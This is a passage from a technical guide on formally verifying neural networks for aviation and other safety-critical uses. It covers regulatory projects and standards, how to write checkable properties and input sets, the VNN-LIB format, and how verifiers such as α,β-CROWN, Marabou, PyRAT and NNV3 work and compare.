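EASA also commissioned Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year project with European Union funding, to research methods that could satisfy its objectives. LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, worked on the representativeness of data; Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy owned by Airbus, worked on generalisation; and the third partner, Numalis, worked on robustness (Numalis, *MLEAP project*, 2024).

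In each area the partners surveyed existing methods, selected promising ones, tried them on toy problems and then applied them to aviation cases. EASA lists three cases: transcribing speech between pilots and air traffic controllers, using ACAS Xu to avoid drone collisions, and using cameras to inspect aircraft for maintenance. A robustness method that works on the few bounded inputs of ACAS Xu may be of little use on speech or images.

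EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a brief announcement of the final report, says that the partners identified and assessed some methods and tools and proposed a general development pipeline as a practical version of the W-shaped process. EASA planned to use the findings in its rulemaking and in the work on ED-324. The announcement names no robustness tool as adequate for certification. Over a year later, Bezzecchi and colleagues still described formal methods as under exploration, so the project had evidently not made them an accepted means of compliance.

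MLEAP's work on robustness also needs some care because Numalis, which led it, sells a robustness analyser. EASA assigned its own expert to the task, and few organisations without a product know the field as well as Numalis does. Still, a regulator that wanted to recommend a class of tools would have better evidence from a comparison run by someone who doesn't sell one. EASA had a second source in ForMuLA, its study with Collins. It says the study identified formal methods as an efficient way to meet objectives in the concept paper. Collins was also an interested party, as a future applicant.

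### Standards outside aviation

Three documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal with neural networks or AI in safety-related products: ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues review them for CERN's control systems and interpret all three as recommending formal methods for high-risk systems. This is stronger support than anything in EASA's published position, but the three documents do not have equal authority.

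ISO/IEC 24029-2, the standard devoted to formal verification of neural networks, gives a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove that a network is robust. It doesn't specify which products need such a proof, but engineers who have decided to produce one can follow it, and suppliers and clients can refer to it in contracts.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO uses to publish on an urgent subject before a full standard exists. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety, the discipline of making sure that protective functions work when needed. It is a technical report (TR), which contains information but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to conform to it. Both documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires their use.

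The process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, has less guidance. Its functional safety standard, IEC 61511, covers *safety instrumented systems*, which are the sensors, logic and valves that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Fink and colleagues report that the standard does not consider neural networks for this purpose. It doesn't prohibit them, but it gives engineers no criteria for using one in a shutdown system and no requirement that a formal proof could satisfy.

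Networks can still do other work in the same plant. Fink and colleagues distinguish a functional requirement, such as keeping a temperature around 30 °C, from a safety requirement, such as never letting it exceed 60 °C. CERN has studied a network that would serve a functional requirement by regulating a cooling tower. If conventional equipment enforces the upper limit independently, the safety case need not depend on the network. A proof about the network then mainly protects against poor control and unnecessary shutdowns.

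### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 15 sets no numerical threshold and prescribes no method, so a manufacturer may support its claim of compliance with formal proofs or tests.

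The robustness duty applies to aircraft equipment indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the chapter of the Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. An avionics maker will therefore meet the duty through EASA's specifications, once the agency adopts them. EASA's rulemaking needs a technical standard to refer to, which also explains the agency's concern about the date of ED-324.

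For other products, the main uncertainty is what will be enough to demonstrate compliance. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) finds a persistent gap between the Act's obligations and the technical means of showing they have been met, and lists robustness among the principles that are hard to turn into measurable tests. A formal property, such as the one for the imaginary bearing monitor, is measurable because it is either true or false. But the Act gives no guidance on which numbers the property should contain, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify them.

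## Turning a requirement into a property that can be checked

A trained network learns from examples, so it comes without a specification. *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), a case study of an infrared wildfire detector at Elbit, concludes that engineers have to design the properties separately.

The value of a verification project often depends on the choice of properties, because a verifier decides only the statement in its input file. If that statement is badly chosen, a month of computing can produce a useless proof. Research benchmarks offer limited guidance. CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks* criticises them as biased towards one class of problems, far from what industrial users need. Manino, of the University of Manchester, sorted the 2025 benchmarks by type of property and found 13 on the robustness of classifiers, 4 on the robustness of numerical estimators,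 only 5 on application-specific properties and only 2 on monotonicity.

### The usual properties

In the formulas below, $N$ is the network, $N_j$ is its $j$-th output, $x_0$ is a recorded input and $X$ is the input set.

*Local robustness* suits classifiers. If $c$ is the correct class for $x_0$, the property is

$$N_c(x)>N_j(x)\ \text{ for all } j\neq c,\quad\text{whenever } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

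where $\|x-x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input value. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, studied a prototype Airbus network that sorts small greyscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or none of these. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and they checked robustness only around those. A robustness score of this kind is hard to interpret without the accuracy next to it.

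No useful classifier can keep its label unchanged under small changes to every possible input, because at the boundary between two classes an arbitrarily small change can alter the label. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a compromise called confidence-based robustness, which allows label changes only close to such a boundary.

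*Bounded output change* is the equivalent for networks that estimate a number:

$$|N(x)-N(x_0)|\le\delta\quad\text{whenever } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

In *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) checks a robustness property of an Airbus research network that predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft from 216 loads. The inputs may vary by 5%, and each output has to stay between a lower and an upper limit. About 45% of the 1,000 test points failed.

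Choosing $\delta$ is hard because the same input change can be noise or information. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the draft of the 24029-2 standard, distinguishes stability, which means not reacting to noise, from sensitivity, which means reacting to informative changes. A 5% change in a load could be noise, but if the load really has risen by 5%, the stress should change too, and a very small $\delta$ would rule out the correct output. The draft also warns against stability properties where the expected behaviour is itself irregular, as in a chaotic system. A sensor with a fixed error of two units needs a tolerance in units rather than a percentage, because 5% of a reading near zero is almost nothing.

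Suppliers and clients should also check that they use terms the same way. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) uses "stability" for small disturbances around training data and "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. Under that usage, a proof of local robustness as defined above would not meet a robustness requirement.

*Monotonicity* compares two inputs that differ in one value:

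$$x_i\ge x_i'\ \text{ and }\ x_k=x_k'\ \text{for all } k\ne i\quad\Longrightarrow\quad N(x)\ge N(x').$$

The last inequality is reversed for an output that should fall, such as a bearing's remaining life as vibration increases. The verifier has to analyse two runs of the network at once, so engineers often fix one of them at a recorded baseline. Refaeli and colleagues do this to check that the detector's confidence never falls below its baseline value as a fire signal gets stronger. This check is weaker, because a confidence that starts at 0.6, rises to 0.9 and then drops to 0.7 would pass even though it fell while the signal was getting stronger.

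Monotonicity also assumes that one input can change while the others stay fixed, which may be physically impossible if the inputs depend on each other. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023), which describes the verification of the Collins life estimator, uses the term in a second sense. There it applies to the sequence of values that a condition indicator takes within a time window, rather than to how the estimate responds to that indicator.

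An *output range* is the simplest property to write:

$$l\le N(x)\le u\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

A bearing monitor should never report a remaining life that is negative or longer than the bearing's design life. Proving this adds little when $X$ is the whole permitted input range, because one line of ordinary code that clips the output gives the same guarantee. An output range is more informative when it applies to a particular region of inputs, as in "if vibration exceeds the alarm level, the estimate is below 100 hours".

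An *input-output rule* for a network $N$ has the form "if $x\in A$, then $N(x)\in B$". Cordeiro and colleagues give an ACAS Xu rule that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Someone has to decide how many degrees count as directly ahead. Cofer reports that a collision avoidance network supplied by Boeing always turned away when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 m apart. It did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which was unintended. A pilot or a regulator can easily judge rules like these, but a set of them covers only the situations that someone thought of.

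*Agreement with a reference model* $g$ is the closest thing to a complete specification, because the reference supplies the right answer everywhere:

$$|N(x)-g(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

A property that compares the network with a reference function $g$ is available only when the network replaces something that already exists, and any mistakes in the reference carry over to the network. Christensen and colleagues use the same lookup tables for training, validation and testing, arguing that the task is to compress a known function, not to generalise from a sample. Before checking the property between grid points, engineers have to decide what the reference is there. If it is the nearest table entry, $g$ is constant within each cell and the property becomes one output range per cell.

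For a smooth reference $g$, the engineer can divide the input space into cells and bound both $g$ and the network $N$ on each. If $N$ lies between $a$ and $b$ on a cell and $g$ lies between $c$ and $d$, the error cannot exceed the larger of $b-c$ and $d-a$. Smaller cells usually give tighter bounds. Clavière similarly uses repeated partitioning to bound generalisation error, but restricts it to functions with few, well-defined and bounded inputs. The reference can also be another network, such as the original when engineers have made a smaller version of it.

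### Choosing the input set

The usual choice for $X$ is a box, in which each input ranges from its minimum to its maximum. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), boxes are popular because efficient methods exist for computing bounds on them and because the exact set of inputs that can occur may be impractical to work out.

In a 2026 talk, Liu of Collins Aerospace described a problem with bounding each input by its minimum and maximum in the training data. The resulting box treats the inputs as independent, but sensor readings in an aircraft are often strongly correlated. Many points in the box therefore can't occur, and a counterexample at one of them is not meaningful for certification.

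Suppose a component computes $y=x_1-x_2$ from two inputs between 0 and 1, and the requirement is $y\le 0.5$. The inputs are readings of the same temperature from two sensors, and in all the real data they differ by at most 0.1. A verifier that checks the whole box $[0,1]^2$ correctly reports that the property fails, because $y=1$ at (1, 0), a point far from any recorded pair of readings. If the input set is restricted to points where $|x_1-x_2|\le 0.1$, which make up only 19% of the box, then $y$ can't exceed 0.1 and the property holds.

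Liu proposes replacing the box with the *convex hull* of the data, which is the smallest convex set that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, it consists of all weighted averages

$$x=\lambda_1p_1+\dots+\lambda_np_n,\qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_n=1,$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the recorded inputs. In the example, every recorded point satisfies $|x_1-x_2|\le 0.1$, so every weighted average does too. The engineer never had to know about the relation between the sensors, because the hull picked it up from the data. Liu reports that leading verifiers can handle such sets directly and that case studies on industrial-scale aerospace networks showed the approach to be effective.

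However, the hull can leave out valid inputs. If one temperature sensor fails and reads 0 while the other correctly reads 0.8, then $y=0.8$ and the requirement fails. This rare input lies outside the hull of data from healthy sensors. The counterexample (1, 0) was impossible only while both sensors worked. Before dismissing a counterexample as impossible, engineers should ask which fault could produce it and whether another part of the product would catch that fault.

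A hull can also contain inputs that never occur. For example, the pressure of air on a moving aircraft grows roughly with the square of its speed. With both scaled from 0 to 1, the data might include the (speed, pressure) pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The hull then contains (0.5, 0.5), but the pressure at half speed is about 0.25. Other curved relations and gaps between operating modes cause the same problem.

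The hull of 1,000 points has at most 1,000 edges in two dimensions but can have about 8 trillion faces in ten, so listing the inequalities that describe it is impractical. Using the weights $\lambda_k$ as variables avoids listing them but adds a variable for every recorded point. High-dimensional hulls also tend to exclude more of the new data, because a new point has more directions in which to fall outside.

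If the set is too large, the verifier may report impossible counterexamples, but any proof still covers every real input. A set that is too small is worse, because the proof may look complete while real inputs lie outside the set. It therefore makes sense to try the box first and shrink it only when impossible counterexamples prevent a proof. Where the engineers understand the physics, they can add a relation by hand with a margin for sensor error, such as $|x_1-x_2|\le 0.15$. The product's software can check a simple inequality like this during operation and reject inputs that violate it.

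For images and long signals, engineers usually fall back on local properties around recorded inputs. For the life estimator, Kirov and colleagues replace global requirements with local properties at the test points. They leave the question of how good this approximation is to future work.

### Physical variations as extra layers

Suppose engineers want to know whether a classifier still works when a 32 by 32 image gets brighter. They could define a property that lets each of the 1,024 pixels vary by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting set of images includes the brighter one, but also every speckle pattern of the same strength. A network might handle brightness well and still fail the property because of the speckle.

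It is better to describe the physical change with a few parameters and let the verifier vary only those. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, write the change as a function $g(x_0,p)$ that takes the recorded image and the parameters $p$ and returns the altered image. They express $g$ as extra layers and place them in front of the network, so the property becomes

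$$N(g(x_0,p))\in Y\quad\text{for every } p\in P,$$

where $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs and $P$ is usually a small box. To the verifier this is an ordinary network with very few inputs. Their method could guarantee robustness to changes about 100 to 1,000 times larger than the same verifiers managed when they treated the change as arbitrary pixel noise.

Elboher and colleagues show how to build the layer for brightness. Each recorded pixel $x_{0,i}$ becomes $x_i=x_{0,i}+b$, so the layer needs one extra input, $b$, connected to every pixel with weight 1. The verifier varies $b$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$ and holds the recorded pixels fixed. If the engineers also let those pixels vary slightly, the same layer covers both noise and brightness.

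Contrast is more awkward. It stretches each pixel's distance from a mean grey value $\mu$:

$$x_i=\mu+c\,(x_{0,i}-\mu).$$

Here the contrast factor $c$ multiplies the pixel value, and verifiers typically can't multiply two variables. The engineers therefore fix the image and build its pixel values into the weights. Every image then needs its own version of the network, and there is no immediate way to add noise.

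Real pixels also saturate at black and white. Mohapatra and colleagues include this effect by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)-\mathrm{ReLU}(v-1)$, which limits each value $v$ to the range from 0 to 1. They build similar layers for hue, saturation, lightness and rotation. Shifting an image by whole pixels needs no extra layer, because engineers can test every possible shift. They can't test every rotation, because even a million angles between 0° and 90° leave gaps of about 0.00009°, and the network could fail inside one of them.

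Signal strength works like brightness. The layer adds a multiple $s$ of a known pattern to a fixed background, and the verifier varies only $s$. Blur often follows a formula that verifiers don't support, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the sensor maker's blur formula and placed it in front of the detector. Any proof then applies to the imitation, so someone has to show separately that the imitation's errors are too small to matter.

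### ONNX and VNN-LIB

A verifier usually takes two files. The ONNX file contains the network, with its layers and weights. The VNN-LIB file contains the property as a list of inequalities on the inputs, $X$, and the outputs, $Y$. For the two temperature sensors, the inequalities would look like this in the notation of version 2.0, which counts from zero:

```
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
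(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (<= (- X[0] X[1]) 0.1))
(assert (<= (- X[1] X[0]) 0.1))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.5))
```

The last line negates the requirement because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. The verifier looks for an input that satisfies every line. If it finds one, it reports "SAT" (satisfiable) and the property is false. If it shows that none exists, it reports "UNSAT" and the property is proved. An engineer who forgot to negate the requirement and wrote `(<= Y[0] 0.5)` would get "SAT" with an input such as (0, 0), even though the component behaves correctly there.

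Writing these files by hand is tedious as well as risky. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, because every pixel needs its own bounds. Engineers normally generate the files with a script. Some write properties in a more readable language, such as CAISAR's, and have software translate them. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) provides the life estimator's ONNX models, sample VNN-LIB properties, test data and the procedures that generate the properties, which other teams can use as a working example.

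The formats have more serious weaknesses. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 never formally defined its syntax, so developers built verifiers that accept incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also provides no way to state whether numbers are real or floating-point, and it allows only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, engineers have to merge them into a single ONNX file, so the file they verify is not the one they deploy. Adding layers to a network creates the same mismatch. A simple precaution is to run the original and extended networks on the recorded inputs and confirm that their outputs match.

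Version 2.0 adds number types, allows several networks in one property and gives each file a precise mathematical meaning. It can't fully make up for ONNX's lack of a formal definition of what its operations compute. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related use, but Roy and colleagues report that it has not announced a release date.

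### How specifications go wrong

A property that every network passes is probably too weak to be useful. For example, a network that reports 500 hours for every bearing satisfies bounded output change and monotonicity, and its output stays between 0 and 1,000. Engineers can test for this weakness by running the verifier on a network they know to be bad, such as an early version or one with random weights. If the bad network passes, then passing is only weak evidence that the good one is sound, and they need a tighter tolerance or an additional property that involves the correct answer.

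A property can also be too strong to be true of any good network. In that case the verifier produces many counterexamples, and the engineers who examine them find that the network's answer is reasonable. The failures often cluster where the correct answer changes quickly or near the boundary between two classes. Another sign is that retraining removes the failures only by reducing accuracy. When the network replaces an existing calculation, the engineers can run that calculation on the counterexample. For the Airbus stress network, they could compute the true stresses at a failing point, and if those also fall outside the limits, the limits are wrong.

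The most dangerous mistake is writing a property that holds trivially, because the verifier reports a proof and nobody has a reason to look further. This happens when no input satisfies the conditions, for instance because someone swapped a minimum and a maximum. Negating a requirement by hand can have the same effect. The negation of "between 0 and 1,000" is "below 0 *or* above 1,000". If an engineer writes "and" instead, no output can satisfy the negated requirement, so every network passes.

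A less obvious error is an input set that is not empty but far too small. The sample query that Roy and colleagues use to illustrate version 1.0 requires each displayed input to be at least 0 and at most 0, which fixes it at 0. This is harmless in a syntax example, but it shows how easily such bounds can be mistaken for a range. Wrong units cause a similar problem. Many networks take inputs rescaled to a standard range, so bounds in feet or degrees describe a region that the component never encounters.

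An unusually fast proof can be a sign of an error in how the property was written, although easy properties are also proved quickly. Two checks catch most of these errors. Engineers can delete the output condition and rerun the verifier, which should then easily find an input that satisfies the remaining conditions. They can also run recorded inputs that the property is supposed to cover through the product's own preprocessing code and confirm that the results satisfy every input condition in the file.

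## How the verification algorithms work and how to choose one

Verification is hard because of the ReLUs, the only nonlinear part of the network. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and a network with many ReLUs can combine these two behaviours in an enormous number of ways. Some verifiers approximate the ReLUs, some work through the combinations, and the best ones do both.

### One small network, three methods

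Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2.$$

The requirement is $y\le 2.5$ for every input in this square.

*Interval propagation* tracks only the smallest and largest value at each step. Both $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, these bounds don't prove the property. As with the earlier toy network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both reach 2 at once, because $h_1$ needs $x_2 = 1$ and $h_2$ needs $x_2 = -1$.

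*Linear bounds* keep the connection to the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the straight line $(z+2)/2$ never falls below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1+x_2+2}{2}+\frac{x_1-x_2+2}{2}=x_1+2\le 3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which removes the contradiction that loosened the interval bound. But the new bound of 3 is still too high because the line overestimates the ReLU. The gap is largest at $z=0$, where the line is at 1 and the ReLU is at 0.

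*Splitting* removes the approximation. If the signs of both sums are known, each ReLU can be replaced by either its input or zero, and $y$ becomes a linear expression.

| $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | $y$ | Upper limit on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| at least 0 | below 0 | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| below 0 | at least 0 | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| below 0 | below 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to one of these four cases, so $y\le 2$ and the requirement holds. Four cases are easy to check, but 50 ReLUs of unknown sign would give about $10^{15}$ cases.

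### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation is the theory behind program analysers such as Astrée. To apply it to a neural network, the verifier encloses the input set in a simple shape, then computes a new shape after each layer, large enough to contain every value the layer can produce from those inputs. In interval propagation, the shape is a box.

A *zonotope* is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. For the small network, write $x_1=e_1$ and $x_2=e_2$. Between −2 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies between $z/2$ and $z/2+1$, so the verifier can enclose each ReLU by adding a new number, $e_3$ or $e_4$:

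$$h_1=\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)+\tfrac12+\tfrac12e_3,\qquad h_2=\tfrac12(e_1-e_2)+\tfrac12+\tfrac12e_4.$$

Adding the two gives $y=1+e_1+\tfrac12e_3+\tfrac12e_4$, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is as good as the linear bound, but the lower limit is worse than the box's 0. A tool can compute both shapes and keep the better limit on each side. Zonotope formulas also get longer, because every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds another $e_i$.

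Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a verifier built on *star sets*. A star set has a centre and directions like a zonotope, but the numbers that multiply the directions must also satisfy a list of linear inequalities:

$$x=c+\alpha_1v_1+\dots+\alpha_mv_m,\qquad P\alpha\le q.$$

The star's inequalities constrain $h$ to be at least 0, at least $z$, and at most $(z+2)/2$. For the small network this gives a range of 0 to 3. However, finding a limit means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. In its exact mode, the NNV3 tool splits the star into two cases at each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and carries both forward.

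*DeepPoly* needs less computation. It stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, and works out numerical limits by substituting these bounds back towards the inputs.

### Linear relaxation and the CROWN family

CROWN uses the same kind of bounds as DeepPoly. It starts from the output expression and replaces neurons with linear bounds, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. To compute an upper limit on the output, it uses a neuron's upper bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive and its lower bound if the coefficient is negative.

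The lower bound leaves some freedom. For a ReLU of unknown sign, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge\alpha z$ is true for every slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In the small network, using the same slope for both neurons gives

$$y\ge\alpha(x_1+x_2)+\alpha(x_1-x_2)=2\alpha x_1\ge-2\alpha.$$

The lower limit is −2 with $\alpha=1$ and 0, which is exact, with $\alpha=0$. A deep network has a slope for every such ReLU, and the best choice for one depends on the others, so a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient ascent (repeated small steps that improve the limit). Any slopes in the range give a valid limit, so the tool can stop adjusting at any time and its result is still sound.

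β-CROWN extends the calculation to subproblems in which the verifier has assumed the signs of some ReLUs, and includes those assumptions in the bound. The calculations consist of large matrix operations, so a graphics card can bound many subproblems at once. This is much of the reason for the family's success.

### Exact encodings

Another approach is to translate the whole network into a problem for a general-purpose solver. *Mixed-integer programming* allows linear constraints on ordinary variables and on variables that must be whole numbers. Each ReLU in the small network needs one variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

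$$h\ge0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le 2a,\quad h\le z+2(1-a).$$

These constraints force $h=z$ if $a=1$ and $h=0$ if $a=0$. The solver then maximises $y$ and finds 2. The limits −2 and 2 on $z$ appear in the constraints, so a tool that first computes tight limits gives the solver an easier problem. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two inequalities gives $2h\le z+2$, the earlier linear bound. Solvers use this relaxed version to discard most combinations without trying them.

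*Satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) combines a solver for true-or-false logic with one for arithmetic. Suppose the verifier is searching for an input with $y>2.5$, and the logical part assumes that $x_1+x_2$ is negative. The arithmetic part finds that $y$ can then be at most 2, so the solver records that $x_1+x_2$ must be at least 0 in any counterexample. On larger problems, recorded facts like this can rule out the same combination of assumptions in many other parts of the search. Marabou is an SMT-based verifier. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in VNN-COMP 2026, uses the same logical search but handles the arithmetic with abstraction.

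### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first computes a fast bound for the whole problem, and splits the problem only if that bound doesn't prove the property. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard algorithm as a queue of subproblems. The verifier takes a subproblem from the queue and calculates the margin by which its bound meets the requirement. If the margin is positive, the property holds for that subproblem. If it is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU and adds two subproblems to the queue, one for each sign of the ReLU's input. The property holds for the whole problem once the queue is empty. It fails if some subproblem still has a negative margin after the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input.

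With linear bounds, the small network takes five steps:

1. On the whole square, $y\le 3$. The margin is −0.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of $x_1+x_2$.
2. If $x_1+x_2<0$, then $h_1=0$ and $y\le(x_1-x_2+2)/2\le 2$. The margin is 0.5, which settles this half.
3. If $x_1+x_2\ge0$, then $y\le(3x_1+x_2+2)/2\le 3$. The margin is still −0.5, so the verifier splits this half on the sign of $x_1-x_2$.
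4. If $x_1-x_2\ge0$ as well, then $y=2x_1\le 2$.
5. If $x_1-x_2<0$, then $y=x_1+x_2\le 2$.

The verifier did not have to split the half in step 2, so it finished with three cases instead of four. In a large network, settling one subproblem early can remove millions of combinations.

The split in step 3 did not improve the margin on one side. Ren and colleagues measured how often splitting makes the margin worse, which can happen when a tool readjusts its slopes after each split. In four of five image classifiers, more than 97% of the paths through the tree of subproblems showed no drop in the margin at any split. In the fifth, 72% did. They used this regularity to skip ahead several splits at a time and then search back for the point where the margin turns positive. Over 500 problems, this cut the average running time by 17–30%.

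A verifier can also split the inputs. Halving the range of $x_1$ narrows the range of both sums, so the lines fit the ReLUs more closely. The bound on $y$ is 1.33 for $x_1$ between −1 and 0. For $x_1$ between 0 and 1 it is 2.67, which is just too high, so the verifier halves that range again and gets bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The bounds on the three resulting boxes prove the requirement without splitting $x_2$.

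Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because fixing the sign of every ReLU's input leaves only linear expressions, which a solver can handle exactly. Sigmoid and softmax are curved, so no finite number of cases makes them linear. Splitting into cases still improves the bounds, but a verifier may never decide a property that holds by only a tiny margin.

### Why some problems are hard

A problem is *NP-complete* if it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

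Verifying ReLU networks is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. Solving the puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", is satisfied. With 1 for true and 0 for false, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c)$ is 1 when the choices violate this clause and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the violations from all the clauses and use a second output to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

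Manino built a VNN-COMP benchmark from 100 random puzzles in this way, half of them with no solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100, although the puzzles have up to 100 variables. Other tools did worse. NNV, for example, found all 50 counterexamples but completed none of the 50 proofs. NP-completeness concerns the worst case and is little help in predicting how long a particular property will take.

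The number of *undecided* ReLUs, those whose input sign the verifier cannot determine, is a much better guide. Both ReLUs in the small network are undecided on the full square. If $x_1$ is between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, both sums are always positive, so $y=2x_1$ and neither ReLU needs to be split.

It is possible to make a problem harder without changing what the network computes. If $z$ is always positive, a designer can replace $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with

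$$c+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-c)-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-z),$$

which has the same value but introduces two undecided ReLUs if $c$ is within the range of $z$. A tool called ReluSplitter generates competition problems by turning decided ReLUs into undecided ones. The two leading verifiers solved all 120 problems in that benchmark, PyRAT solved 94 and NNV 57.

The number of inputs matters most for tools that split inputs. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but 2^3072 boxes, a 925-digit number, for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

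A wider input set leaves more ReLUs undecided. Tumlin and colleagues checked a handwritten-digit classifier on 25 images. With NNV3, the verification time rose from 6 seconds when each pixel could change by 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255.

However, how a network was trained can affect verification time more than the width of the input set does. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six classifiers that he had trained to be easier to verify, with 10,000 properties each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. For the two classifiers trained for pixel changes of 2/255, the verifier timed out on 14% of properties for the larger and 7% for the smaller. For the two trained for 8/255, it timed out on only about 1%, even though their input sets were four times as wide in every direction. Training for larger changes probably leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, but it lowers accuracy. The pair trained for 8/255 classified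 about 57% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 84% for the pair trained for 2/255.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Method | Layers and functions | Complete? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound; mixed-integer programming for small networks | Fully connected, convolutional, pooling, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions | For ReLU networks | Public source code; some problems need Gurobi |
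| Marabou | SMT-based search | Mainly fully connected and convolutional, with piecewise-linear functions | For piecewise-linear networks | Open source |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes with branch and bound | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor | For ReLU networks | Closed source; free for academic research |
| NNV3 | Star sets | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph, 3D convolutional; no attention layers, so no transformers | In exact mode, for ReLU networks | Open source; needs MATLAB |
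| MathWorks library | Interval bounds; DeepPoly for classifier robustness | Fully connected, convolutional, residual | No | Commercial; needs MATLAB |

Tumlin and colleagues, who develop NNV3, compared it with the MathWorks library. In the 2025 release they tested, the library could check a limit on an output only with interval bounds, and it proved none of 40 ACAS Xu properties. NNV3's approximate mode proved 19, taking less than a second on average. Its exact mode, though more precise, proved only 17 because it reached the 15-minute time limit on another 17.

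The results for the Collins life estimators are harder to interpret. Both tools reported violations of 47 out of 62 properties, while the best competition tools found 17 violations in a set of the same size. The two sets may differ, because Collins supplies a script that generates some of the properties at random, but a client should find out why the counts differ before relying on either one.

The library's add-on for α,β-CROWN, available since the first release of 2026, helps when interval bounds are too weak to decide a property. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the add-on. An engineer who already works in MATLAB can start with the built-in functions and pass the undecided properties to α,β-CROWN, the stronger verifier.

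NNV3 also has a mode for networks too large for its exact analysis, but it gives a probability rather than a proof. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on three properties of the small YOLO detector from VNN-COMP. With 99.9% confidence, an input drawn at random from the set has at least a 99.9% probability of meeting the property. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the detector's 72 properties, so it is worth trying another tool before accepting a probability in place of a proof.

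### What the competition results mean

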